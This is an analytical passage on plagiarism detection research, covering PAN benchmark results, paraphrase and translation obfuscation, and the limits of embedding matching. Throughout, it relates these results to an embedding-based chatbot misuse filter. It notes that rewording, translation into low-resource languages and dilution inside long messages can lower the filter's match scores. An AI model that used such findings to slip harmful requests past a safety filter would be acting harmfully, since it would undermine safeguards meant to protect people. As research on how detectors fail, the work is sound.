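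These writers were paid to imitate plagiarists, so Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also labelled about 150 cases of real reuse, some from plagiarism reported online and some from newspapers that had adapted agency copy. Substitutions made up 36% of the changes in the online cases and 27% in the newspaper cases, while additions and deletions made up 23% and 29%. The proportions are similar in a later corpus of sentence pairs from the news, which Wahle, Gipp and Ruas (2023) analyse in *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* using an extended typology of 26 types. About a third of the changes in that corpus are substitutions, and 28% are additions and deletions. People who reword a text seem to do mostly what is easiest, swapping words and leaving some out.

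To see which changes hurt detection, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the pairs into six groups by their mix of changes. They left out substitution because nearly every pair contained it. The table shows what stands out in each group and the highest recall any detector from the 2010 competition reached on it.

| What stands out in the group | Changes per pair | Highest recall |
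|---|---|---|
| Stretches left identical | 7.7 | 0.40 |
| Spelling and format | 13.8 | 0.20 |
| Changes of order | 14.3 | 0.17 |
| Additions and deletions | 14.1 | 0.12 |
| Compounds, possessives and similar constructions taken apart or put together | 14.1 | 0.10 |
| Semantics-based changes | 13.5 | 0.08 |

The easiest group has about half as many changes per pair as any other, so the density of changes matters. The other five groups have nearly the same density, but their recall ranges from 0.08 to 0.20. The type of change probably matters too, although the differences are small and precision did not exceed 0.10 in any group.

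Substitution alone doesn't explain the misses. Pairs had roughly six substitutions each in both the easiest and hardest groups. These made up 75% of the changes in the easiest group but 47% in the hardest, where the writers had also made many more changes of other kinds. This fits the bridge example, where a matcher could still find a good deal after two synonym swaps but almost nothing after the mixture of changes.

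No detector did well on every group. Nawab and colleagues' detector, which searched for the longest identical stretches of text, had the highest recall on the easiest group, at 0.40, but its recall fell to 0.03 on the semantics-based group. Costa-jussà and colleagues' detector removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems and compared them individually. It had the highest recall on four of the six groups, including the hardest, but ranked far from the top in the competition as a whole. Because it matched so loosely, only 18% of what it reported on the full collection was correct.

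These results cover only short passages and detectors that mostly compared words or characters. No detector exceeded a recall of 0.13 across the whole P4P corpus, about half the best result on human rewriting of all lengths.

### Synonym tools and early language models

Rewording by hand takes effort, and for years students have used online tools that replace words automatically. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, measured how well two commercial plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, coped with two such tools, SpinBot and SpinnerChief. They assembled documents from copied paragraphs and recorded the percentage of text that each checker reported as matching. These are the results for paragraphs from Wikipedia:

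| Version | Turnitin | PlagScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | 98.7% | 65.0% |
| SpinnerChief, default setting | 74.5% | 19.1% |
| SpinnerChief, stronger setting | 50.1% | 3.1% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 0.5% |

SpinnerChief replaced an average of about 13% of the words at its default setting and 19% at the stronger one. If the replacements fell at random, about half of all five-word sequences would survive the default setting and a third would survive the stronger one. Turnitin reported more matching text than that, so it probably uses shorter sequences or tolerates gaps, while PlagScan reported much less.

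Each percentage comes from only 20 documents, and a matching percentage is not the same as recall. A teacher who sees that 30% of an essay matches Wikipedia will probably look into it, and then the disguise has failed, whereas a 0.5% match would not prompt anyone to look.

Turnitin matched only 5.4% of the unaltered text copied from student theses, apparently because it had few theses in its database. A misuse filter that matches requests against known examples will likewise miss even undisguised requests if it has no suitable example to compare them with.

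The tools' output was often clumsy. SpinBot, for example, turned the mathematical term "operator algebras" into "administrator algebras". Language models removed this weakness. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could tell original paragraphs from machine-paraphrased ones. They were right 82% of the time for SpinnerChief but only 53% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, when guessing would give 50%. The best automatic detector, GPT-3 itself, reached an F1 score of about 66% on GPT-3's paraphrases. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by choosing, from several candidates, paraphrases that kept the meaning but shared few words with the original.

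PlagScan scored no better than guessing on GPT-3's paraphrases in this experiment, but that is poor evidence about how often it misses a reworded copy. The experiment tested whether PlagScan could identify text that a machine had reworded, not whether it could match that text to its source. It counted a paragraph as machine-paraphrased if PlagScan matched more than half of it, but an unaltered Wikipedia paragraph would match its source too. Recognising machine paraphrase would also do little to improve a misuse filter, because many people use a language model to tidy up harmless requests.

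### PAN 2025: paragraphs reworded by language models

PAN stopped running its plagiarism detection task after 2015 and revived it in 2025 to test how well detectors match text that language models have reworded. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), the organisers started from 100,000 scientific papers and paired each with the most similar other paper they could find. In most pairs, they then replaced between 20% and 100% of one paper's paragraphs with reworded paragraphs from the other. The finished collection has 78,038 pairs, of which 54,173 contain plagiarism.

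The organisers used three models to reword the text: Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They gave the models three kinds of instruction. For 60% of the paragraphs, they requested only a paraphrase. For another 30%, they told the model to rebuild the sentences and share as few words as possible with the source. For the remaining 10%, they also gave the model the preceding paragraph and told it to make its text fit with that paragraph.

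A detector had to find the reworded paragraphs and match each to its source. As a link to earlier years, the organisers ran PAN's n-gram baseline from 2012. They also built three embedding baselines. These worked much like an exemplar-matching filter, but they compared the paragraphs of the two papers, using a threshold set on training data. Two used general-purpose language models, Qwen2 and Llama, and the third used Linq, a model trained specifically to find related texts.

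The table shows these baselines and the four teams' detectors. The figures pool the characters of all passages, so longer passages count for more. The last two columns come from a run on PAN's 2012 collection.

| Detector | Method | Recall 2025 | Precision 2025 | Recall on 2012 data | Precision on 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 baseline | Word n-grams | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Linq | Paragraph embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
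| Qwen2 | Paragraph embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama | Paragraph embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Foshan University | Sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Yukino | Averaged word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.48 | not run | not run |
| Chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | Several similarity scores | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Jrluo | Word overlap, then a classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

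The n-gram baseline found only 8% of the plagiarised text, while Linq found 82%. This is the clearest evidence that embeddings can find much of the reworded text that word matching misses. But the results depend heavily on the embedding model. Llama had lower recall and precision than Yukino, which uses word embeddings from the 2010s produced by a far smaller model.

Jrluo's result shows how a first-stage filter can undermine a good classifier. The detector discarded sentence pairs with too little word overlap before they reached its classifier. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect that this filtering caused the low recall, which is plausible because thorough paraphrasing produces pairs with little word overlap.

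Almost every detector had its highest recall on plagiarism made with the simplest instruction, and all of them had their lowest recall on plagiarism made with the most demanding one. Nearly all detected a larger share of Mistral's paraphrases than of the other two models'. Mistral was the smallest of the three models and followed its instructions poorly, sometimes adding explanations or invented facts, so its output is a weak test of careful rewording.

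### Shared topic and shared source

The 2025 collection also contains "altered" paragraphs, in which a language model had reworded the paper's own text without taking anything from the paired source. The organisers included them to discourage detectors that merely recognise machine-written text, because many researchers legitimately use a language model to polish their writing. Marking an altered paragraph as plagiarism counted as a false alarm.

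The Llama baseline flagged altered but innocent paragraphs about twice as often as plagiarised ones, and Qwen2 also flagged them more often. The four teams' detectors flagged altered paragraphs less often than plagiarised ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the false alarms to how they built the pairs. Two papers on the same narrow subject contain many paragraphs that lie close together in embedding space, even if neither author has read the other. This explains why innocent paragraphs scored high, but not why they scored higher than plagiarised ones.

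Precision alone doesn't show how much innocent text a detector flags. Linq and the n-gram baseline had nearly the same precision, 0.58 and 0.59, but Linq reported about ten times as much text. For every 100 characters of real plagiarism, the n-gram baseline marked 8 correctly and about 6 wrongly, whereas Linq marked 82 correctly and about 59 wrongly. An operator who switched from the baseline to Linq would catch far more reworded text but also flag about ten times as much innocent text.

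A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall, and there may be no threshold that separates the two kinds of text well. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested 19 embedding models on pairs of sentences that use almost the same words. Some pairs are paraphrases and others differ in meaning, such as "the old bridge closed before the new one opened" and "the new bridge closed before the old one opened". Deng balanced the word overlap between the two kinds of pair so that it could not be used to tell them apart. For most models, cosine scores separated them with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.65, and the best model reached 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5.

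These pairs are close to the hardest one could devise. On Quora questions, again balanced for word overlap, three of the models reached 0.81 to 0.83. Quora pairs that are not duplicates tend to differ in subject as well as meaning, and embeddings are good at detecting differences in subject. Frias's earlier result, an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 for the two best configurations, came from much smaller sets, so Deng's lower figures deserve more weight for near-identical wording.

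Simple classifiers reading a language model's internal state scored 0.90 to 0.96 when the model had processed both sentences together, but stayed near chance when it had processed them separately. The information needed to tell the pairs apart was therefore available, but comparing two finished embeddings did not recover it. Exemplar-matching filters compare finished embeddings so that they can embed their exemplars in advance.

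Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, take a different approach to the same problem. They point out that two people writing independently about one topic can produce very similar texts, while a thoroughly reworded copy may look little like its source. Instead of similarity, they measure how much easier a suspicious text P becomes to predict once a language model has read the possible source S:

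gain = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

Here p(P) is the probability that the model assigns to the text on its own, and p(P | S) is the probability it assigns given the source. The gain is the sum of the gains for the individual words or word pieces. If the source raises the probability that the next word is "cable" from 5% to 40%, that word contributes log 8, or about 2.1. A word that is already likely from the topic alone contributes little, because its probability has less room to rise.

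On pairs drawn from the PAN 2025 data, this method had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.92. The precision somewhat overstates its performance, because 70% of the pairs were real cases and a detector that flagged every pair would have scored 0.70. Guo and colleagues also tested it on pairs of news articles about the same event, and it flagged only 0.125% of them as reuse. They had calibrated the detector for this test, so the rate might be higher on unfamiliar material, but the result suggests that a detector can learn to distinguish texts that share a source from texts that only share a topic.

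Two students who independently write the same sentence have not plagiarised, but a misuse filter should block two people who independently ask a model for the same harmful thing, whether or not either person has seen the exemplar. Some of a plagiarism detector's false alarms would therefore be correct detections for a misuse filter. Flagging a harmless question on the same subject as an exemplar is a false alarm for both systems, and the altered paragraphs are the closest equivalent in PAN's data.

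### Old data and the 2026 round

The 2025 detectors did badly on the 2012 collection. Foshan University's recall fell from 0.57 to 0.03 and Linq's from 0.82 to 0.45, while the old n-gram baseline's rose from 0.08 to 0.35, and it made almost no false detections. Part of the fall comes from how the plagiarism was planted. The 2025 plagiarism consists of whole paragraphs, so a detector could compare paragraph with paragraph. In the older collection, a planted passage can start and end anywhere, and Linq reported each passage it found in about eight pieces. The detectors' thresholds had also been set on the 2025 training data. The drop is therefore stronger evidence of the risk of setting up a detector for one kind of text than of a weakness in embeddings. A filter's operator who sets a threshold on one set of examples takes the same risk.

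The organisers were not satisfied with their own test either. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, call the 2025 set-up unrealistic and say that simple embedding similarity found the replaced paragraphs relatively easily. For 2026 they had language models write whole new papers out of existing ones. (The leaderboard on PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* page carries the heading "2026" but repeats the 2025 results.)

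*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results. Four language models generated new papers, each by merging two to four existing ones, and detectors had to find the sources of 200 of these papers in a collection of 100,000. Recall here means the share of a paper's sources that the detector ranks among its top ten candidates.

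| Method | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Numbers in common | 0.17 |
| E5 embeddings | 0.43 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.58 |
| E5 embeddings and BM25 | 0.61 |
| Best team's combination of embeddings and BM25 | 0.85 |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It beat Linq, the previous year's best method. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to technical terms, which often survive even heavy rewording and are numerous in a long paper. Adding BM25 to the E5 embeddings raised recall from 0.43 to 0.61, so the two methods evidently find different sources. The best team also used single sentences as queries, which worked better than using longer passages or the whole paper.

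The advantage of word matching depends on the data. The organisers had used other language models to select papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, which probably helped every method. In a second collection without this selection, where one model merged three papers in a single step, BM25 and Linq scored almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.53.

Both collections favour BM25 more than a filter's traffic would. A scientific paper runs to thousands of words, so dozens of rare terms can remain even after most of its original phrasing is gone. A chatbot request may contain only one or two rare terms, and replacing them could leave a word matcher with nothing distinctive to match.

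## Translation into another language and back

Someone can disguise a text by translating it into another language and leaving it there, or by translating it back into the original language, as PAN's organisers did in cyclic translation. The two methods cause different problems for a matcher. A round trip through German might turn the earlier bridge sentence into "After cracks were discovered in the main cable, engineers closed the old bridge". This version has a 3-gram overlap of only 0.17 with the original, but it keeps 10 of the 12 words, and its word-count cosine is 0.82. A round trip produces a fairly mild paraphrase, and the winning detector of PAN 2014 recovered 89% of such text.

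Text that stays in German is much harder to match. "Ingenieure sperrten die alte Brücke, nachdem sie Risse im Hauptseil entdeckt hatten" means the same as the original but shares no words with it, so every score based on whole words is zero. Sorting the words, cutting them to their stems or looking up English synonyms doesn't help, because these steps all need some shared vocabulary. Only names, numbers and words that both languages spell alike would still match, and this sentence has none.

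A filter with English exemplars faces the same problem when a request arrives in German. A student who copies from a foreign source translates it. People who write to a chatbot in German, however, are mostly not disguising anything, and they have usually never seen the exemplar, so they use their own words. Evidence about independently worded texts with the same meaning is therefore more relevant to filters than evidence about exact translations.

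### Two ways to bridge languages

*Deep Investigation of Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods* (2017) sorts detection methods into five families. One machine-translates the text and then looks for matches within a single language. The other four compare texts in the two languages directly, using similar spelling, dictionaries, collections of texts on the same topics, or collections of exact translations.

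Translating requests before matching them lets an operator keep the existing matcher and examples. Abdelaal et al. (2025), in *Plagiarism detection across languages*, cite a 2014 English–Arabic detector that translated the text and then compared short codes computed from it. Its developers reported 81% recall and 97% precision, even though the two languages differ in script and grammar.

Translation can erase distinctions between terms. *Detecting Cross-Language Plagiarism using Open Knowledge Graphs* (Stegmüller, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German Wikipedia sentence containing "Volkswirtschaftslehre", "Nationalökonomie" and "Wirtschaftswissenschaft". Google Translate turned all three into "economics", so the English sentence described economics as a branch of economics.

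Multilingual embeddings avoid the translation step. A model trained on many sentences paired with their translations learns to place the two sentences in each pair close together. The German and English bridge sentences should then have similar embeddings, and a filter can compare them by cosine similarity as if they were in one language. How well this works depends on how much the model has learned about each language.

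*Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection* (Bakhteev et al., 2021) describes a detector that uses both methods. It translates a document to find likely sources, then compares sentences using multilingual embeddings. The first stage doesn't need very good translation, so the system can chain several translation tools together to cover every pairing of 100 languages.

### Character, concept and alignment models

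Before multilingual embeddings, researchers tried several ways of directly comparing texts in different languages. Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection*, tested three of them on English paired with German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Polish. They used 10,000 European Union legal documents, which exist in all six languages as exact translations, and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The different language versions of a Wikipedia article cover the same topic, but their authors may have written them independently.

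The simplest method compares runs of three characters after removing accents. French "câble" then matches English "cable" completely, while Dutch "kabel" shares no three-character runs with the English word. The method therefore works best between related languages with similar spelling.

The concept-based method describes each text by its similarity to thousands of Wikipedia articles in its own language. A German text about bridges scores high on the German article "Brücke", and an English one scores high on "Bridge". Because the two articles correspond, the two lists of scores can be compared without translating either text.

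The alignment-based method uses a dictionary of translation probabilities, which a program estimates from sentences paired with their translations. It adds up the probabilities for all pairs of words across the two texts and subtracts 0.1 for each word that has no translation in the other text. It then multiplies the result by a factor for length:

length factor = exp(−½ × ((r − μ) / σ)²)

Here r is the length of the foreign text divided by the length of the English one, μ is the usual ratio for that language, and σ is how much the ratio varies. For German, μ is 1.089 and σ is 0.268, so a German text 1.6 times as long as the English one gets a factor of 0.16 and is probably not its translation. For Polish, σ is 6.399, so a text with the same ratio gets a factor of 0.998. Length therefore barely helps to identify Polish translations, which may be one reason the method did badly on Polish.

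The alignment-based method was nearly perfect at finding a document's counterpart in the other language among the legal texts, except in Polish, but it was poor on Wikipedia in every language. The character-based method beat the concept-based one in most cases.

A second experiment tested whether the methods ranked other documents sensibly. Potthast and colleagues used each method to rank foreign documents by their similarity to an English one. They then used an ordinary word-based measure to rank the same documents by their similarity to the English document's foreign counterpart. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

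| Language | Legal texts: alignment | Legal texts: concepts | Legal texts: characters | Wikipedia: alignment | Wikipedia: concepts | Wikipedia: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| French | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

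The alignment-based method scored highest on legal texts in three of the five languages, but never exceeded 0.18 on Wikipedia. It had learned its dictionary from other legal texts in the same collection, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar subjects. The rest probably comes from the looser match between Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what a filter handles. No method was best throughout, and the researchers suspected that the differences between languages came mostly from the software used to prepare each language's text.

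### Why translating first worked at PAN, and where it failed

Many teams in PAN's 2010 competition translated all the non-English documents into English, often with an online service such as Google Translate. Potthast and colleagues report that every team that did so succeeded on the translated passages. The best detector had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.92 on them. Four others had a recall between 0.37 and 0.52, while twelve of the 18 detectors found less than a tenth of the text.

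The test itself probably explains much of this success. The passages were machine translations, so a detector that translated the same sources with a similar service would get much the same English. It could then match that English to the passage almost as if the passage were a verbatim copy.

The organisers expected passages translated by people to be much harder to detect, and in 2011 they tested something close to this by having people correct machine translations. About 1% of the passages, or roughly 600, were corrected this way. The winner's score fell from 0.88 to 0.26 on the corrected passages, which was a typical drop, and no other detector exceeded 0.11 on them. Potthast and colleagues report that a detector by Cooke and colleagues fell from 0.55 to 0.11, and one that relied on a custom translation dictionary fell from 0.24 to 0.01. When a person changes the wording, translating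 the source again no longer reproduces it. Text that someone translated from scratch might be harder still, since these passages began as machine translations.

Writers who reuse text from another language also tend not to translate it literally. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with about 237,000 reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. It found reused material in 52% of the Slovenian agency's articles, and most of it was not literal translation. A benchmark made of machine translations therefore overstates how well detectors would find such material.

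Stegmüller and colleagues tried to detect loose translation by comparing the people, places and concepts that texts mention. They looked these up in Wikidata, an open database that gives each one the same identifier in every language. On translations that kept the sense but not the wording, their method's plagdet score was more than twice that of the best competing method, though a doubled score can still leave many passages undetected.

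### Results by language

More recent detectors use language models trained on many languages, but their results still vary by language. *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector with two stages. The first replaces each word with a code for its most common meaning, taken from a multilingual thesaurus, and searches for passages with the same codes. The second uses XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in 100 languages, to check whether two sentences are translations of each other.

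They tested the detector on 400 automatically generated documents in each of five languages, with passages taken from a collection of 120,000 English texts:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Armenian | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Armenian probably did worse than Spanish because there is far less Armenian text to learn from. German's poor result is more surprising, since German is closely related to English and has plenty of text. Avetisyan and colleagues suspect that compound words are the cause. If the thesaurus doesn't list "Hauptseil", for example, the search can't connect it with "main cable". Their test of the second stage alone supports this explanation. On pairs of sentences, its recall on German was 0.94, as high as on any other language, so the loss probably occurs in the thesaurus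 search.

Their method is meant to work without machine translation, but it needed translation to build the thesaurus. In a test with Russian documents, recall was only 0.175 when the search returned a single candidate. It rose to 0.747 after the researchers filled gaps in the thesaurus with machine-translated words. Recall would have risen less for a language without a good machine translator.

### Sentences that nearly match

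A detector also has to reject foreign sentences that resemble the source but mean something else. To test this, Avetisyan and colleagues translated one sentence of each pair in an English collection, where some pairs are paraphrases and others are only similar. The second stage of their detector had a recall of 0.89 to 0.94 across the five languages, but its precision was only 0.70 to 0.74. About two thirds of the pairs are true paraphrases, so accepting every pair would have given a precision of about 0.67. The detector therefore rejected few of the pairs that were only similar. On an easier English–Russian test, where the wrong candidates were unrelated sentences with similar wording, its precision was 0.93.

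*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) compares matching sentences directly across languages with translating them into English first. The researchers took German and French news sentences with their translations and had GPT-4 write four distractors for each, with similar wording but a different meaning. In one, a party "refuses" its election programme instead of adopting it. An embedding model passed if it placed a sentence closer to its true translation than to any distractor. The researchers then translated everything into English and repeated the test.

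| Embedding model | Direct comparison | After translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Multilingual MPNet | 91.6% | 88.7% |
| Multilingual E5 large | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Multilingual GTE | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Multilingual E5 base | 87.1% | 90.8% |

Guessing would give 20%, so all the models did well, and neither direct comparison nor translation was better in general. LaBSE, which Google trained specifically to recognise translations, did better when it compared the languages directly. The researchers examined 279 sentences on which it succeeded directly but failed after translation. In most of them, the translation model had replaced a specific term with a broad English one, as in the economics example. E5 base gained almost four points from translation, perhaps because its training on search tasks had concentrated on English. The translation model dates from 2021,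 and a better one might lose fewer distinctions.

### Languages with little text

German and French are among the best-documented languages in the world. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on more than 275 languages to find out whether multilingual embeddings work equally well for others. Their method needs only an English text and its translation. A program changes one element of the English sentence, for example turning "The doctor believes the treatment works" into "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The model passes if it places the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

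The researchers made four kinds of change: adding a negation, swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". The table shows the average accuracy of four models on two of the three collections.

| Embedding model | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.823 |
| Multilingual E5 large instruct | 0.899 | 0.842 |
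| BGE-M3 | 0.885 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.839 | 0.723 |

Every model did worse on the larger collection. Michail and colleagues attribute this to the collection's many languages with little written text, because the difference disappeared when they compared only the languages that all the collections shared. BGE-M3, the model Alanova and colleagues mainly used for their filter, chose the wrong sentence more than one time in five on the larger collection.

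Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more text. Average accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.77 with that language's share of a large web collection that several of the models' developers had used for training. Accuracy was lower in languages whose words the models split into many small pieces, which happens when a model's vocabulary contains few whole words from the language. For one model whose developers had published their data, the number of paired sentences in the later stage of training mattered more than the amount of plain text in the first.

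Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, is an extreme case. Accuracy on its six written forms was typically 10% to 20% below each model's average, and generally lowest for the forms with the fewest speakers. BGE-M3 scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on them.

Using a larger model does not reliably help. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has far more parameters than LaBSE but did worse on all three collections. In the largest collection, accuracy was also about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although the program had changed only one sentence in each paragraph. The unchanged sentences probably dilute the difference, much as a long conversation dilutes the score of a single message.

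These results are strong evidence that multilingual embeddings are not language-neutral, but they don't show how many foreign-language requests a filter would miss. The tests measure only which of two English sentences is closer to a foreign-language one, whereas a filter compares a score with a fixed threshold. A model could place a Romansh sentence closer to the right English one and still give that pair a score of 0.5, below a threshold of 0.66. It could also fail the test but give both English sentences high scores, so the filter would catch the harmful request but might also refuse a harmless one. An operator would have to measure scores in each language to know which error is more common.

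### How much of the problem is solved

Detectors can find most machine-translated text between English and languages such as Spanish and French, provided that they have the source. Results for Russian are slightly worse, and the low figure for German seems to be due to a flaw in one method. Detectors can also mostly handle text translated into another language and back, at least when ordinary translation services produce it. For languages with little written text, there is little evidence, and most of it is unfavourable to detectors. *A Systematic Review of Multilingual Plagiarism Detection*, which covers work from 2014 to 2025, analyses ten language pairs in depth, a tiny share of the possible ones.

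Free translation and independent wording remain difficult to match even in well-documented languages. This is the larger problem for a filter, because someone who writes a request in their own language is not translating an exemplar. Alanova and colleagues tested English exemplars on Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which all have a great deal of written text, so even a good result there would be weak evidence that matching works for Armenian or Romansh.

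## Restructuring: summary, reordering and reuse of ideas

A translator usually keeps the order of the sentences, so a detector can still pair most of them with their originals. Restructuring breaks up those pairs by changing a text above the level of the sentence, whether by condensing it, rearranging it, merging it with other texts, or keeping only its idea or line of reasoning. Summary was the hardest form of obfuscation to detect in PAN's 2014 comparison, where only one of 29 detectors recovered more than half of the summarised text.

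### Why comparing meanings is not enough

Take a short notice about a library:

- "Rain came through the library roof in March, so the reading room closed."
- "Staff moved nine thousand books to an empty school."
- "Roofers finished the repairs in August, two months late."
- "Visits have risen by a third since the room reopened."

A summary might read "After a five-month closure for roof repairs, the reading room is busier than before." A word matcher would find little in common with the notice beyond "the reading room". An embedding model should do better, because it can match "busier" with "visits have risen", which means much the same. But the summary combines points from three sentences of the notice, and no single sentence has the same meaning. None of them states the length of the closure, which a reader has to work out from two dates.

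A simple model gives an idea of how much this lowers a score. Suppose that every point a text makes has its own direction in embedding space, at right angles to all the others, and that a text's embedding is the sum of its points. If one text makes a points, another makes b, and they share m, their cosine similarity is:

cos = m / √(a × b)

The notice makes four points, one per sentence, and the summary makes three of them.

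| Comparison | m | a | b | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notice and a rearranged copy of it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The notice and the summary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| One sentence of the notice and the summary | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| The notice and an article that merges it with two others of equal length | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.58 |
| The notice and a 12-point article that contains the summary | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.43 |

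Only the first two comparisons would count as matches at the threshold of 0.66 that Alanova and colleagues chose for their filter. The summary is easy to match when all of it is compared with the whole notice, but not when it is compared sentence by sentence or placed inside a longer text. Real sentences on one subject overlap in meaning, so real texts would score higher than these, but so would innocent texts on the same subject.

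Rearrangement has no effect in this model because a sum does not depend on order. It is more harmful to detectors that align two texts from beginning to end, since moving a paragraph splits one long match into several short ones, which many detectors discard.

The dilution in the last two rows also occurs in practice. Guo and colleagues used the embedding model BGE-M3 to search about 87,000 candidates for the sources of PAN's 200 merged papers from 2026. When they embedded each paper whole, 52% of the true sources ranked in the top ten, compared with 73% when they searched by sentence. Word matching with BM25 improved less, from 52% to 60%. Searching by sentence requires many more comparisons, which gives innocent sentences more chances to match something.

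Their own score measures how much easier a text becomes to predict once a model has read the source. This score is also diluted when averaged over the whole text, so for this search they averaged only the 2% of words or word pieces with the largest gains. Using the score to reorder one list of candidates raised the share of sources that ranked in the top ten from 77% to 87%.

Merging several texts also hides some sources better than others. To produce the 2026 papers, PAN's organisers had a language model merge two papers, then merge the result with a third, and sometimes with a fourth. At each step, the model combined the two abstracts, cut the combined text to about a third of its length, and wrote a full paper around it. Material from the first two papers could therefore go through two or three rewrites, while material from the last went through only one. Greiner-Petter and colleagues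 report that for papers with three sources, most teams' detectors often found the last source and missed the other two. Of the four language models used for merging, two small ones lost more of the early material than the others.

The early sources could still be found, though. The best team's detector, which searched with single sentences, ranked 96% of all sources among its top 100 candidates.

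### Detectors built for summaries

The summaries in PAN's collection are a fairly demanding test. In *Automatic Generation of Summary Obfuscation Corpus for Plagiarism Detection*, Miranda-Jiménez and Stamatatos (2017) describe building this part of the collection from 237 news articles, each with two summaries. The summary writers did more than string together sentences from the articles, and often paraphrased throughout, which Miranda-Jiménez and Stamatatos think is why detectors did badly. In one example, they took a roughly 90-word summary of an article about a series of military plane crashes and planted it in a report on a different crash.

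Even so, the summary keeps phrases such as "plunged into the Atlantic" and the names of the squadron and its base. Methods built for summaries try to use these remnants, which are few and far apart. The 2014 winner's permissive setting and Glinos's search for clusters of frequent long words both had high precision on summaries but recall below 0.5.

*Monolingual Plagiarism Detection and Paraphrase Type Identification* (Alvi, 2020) describes a later detector that has higher recall but is wrong more often. The paper calls it a cascade because it tests for one kind of disguise after another. The detector first finds every run of at least three words that the two documents share. If any run has 40 words or more, it treats the pair as verbatim copying. Otherwise, it calculates the standard deviation of the gaps between successive shared runs in each document, and treats the pair as a summary if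 the two standard deviations differ by at least 150 characters. Any remaining pair with shared runs goes to a third method, designed for scrambled and translated text.

Suppose an article and a suspicious passage share five phrases. The gaps between consecutive phrases are 100, 900, 300 and 1,200 characters in the article, and 60, 110, 40 and 90 characters in the passage. The standard deviations of these gaps are about 444 and 27 characters. Because they differ by 417, the detector would correctly classify the passage as a summary.

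On PAN's summaries, Alvi's detector had a recall of 0.75 and a plagdet score of 0.699, compared with 0.41 and 0.56 for the 2014 winner. Its precision was only 0.68, so about a third of what it reported was wrong. On translated text, its recall was 0.73, below the winner's 0.89. The rule can also miss summaries whose phrases are evenly spaced, because it measures how irregular the gaps are and not how long they are. If the phrases were exactly 600 characters apart in the article and 75 in the summary, both standard deviations would be zero and the test would miss the summary.

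These results may not hold as well on other texts, because Alvi tried limits from 100 to 200 characters and kept the one with the highest plagdet score, apparently on the same data that produced the final results. Several methods from 2016 to 2018 had already scored higher, although Alvi describes the score as the best to date.

### A flaw in the summary scores

The way PAN scores summaries is a more serious problem. PAN's recall counts characters in the planted passage and its source together, and for summaries the source is always the entire article. Belyy, Dubova and Nekrasov found in *Improved Evaluation Framework for Complex Plagiarism Detection* (2018) that the articles were on average six to eight times as long as the summaries, so recall depends mostly on how much of the article a detector marks.

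If a summary has 600 characters and the article has 5,400, a detector that marks one 100-character sentence of the summary and the whole article has a recall of 5,500/6,000, or 0.92. A detector that marks the whole summary but only half of the article has a recall of 3,300/6,000, or 0.55, although it has found all of the suspicious text.

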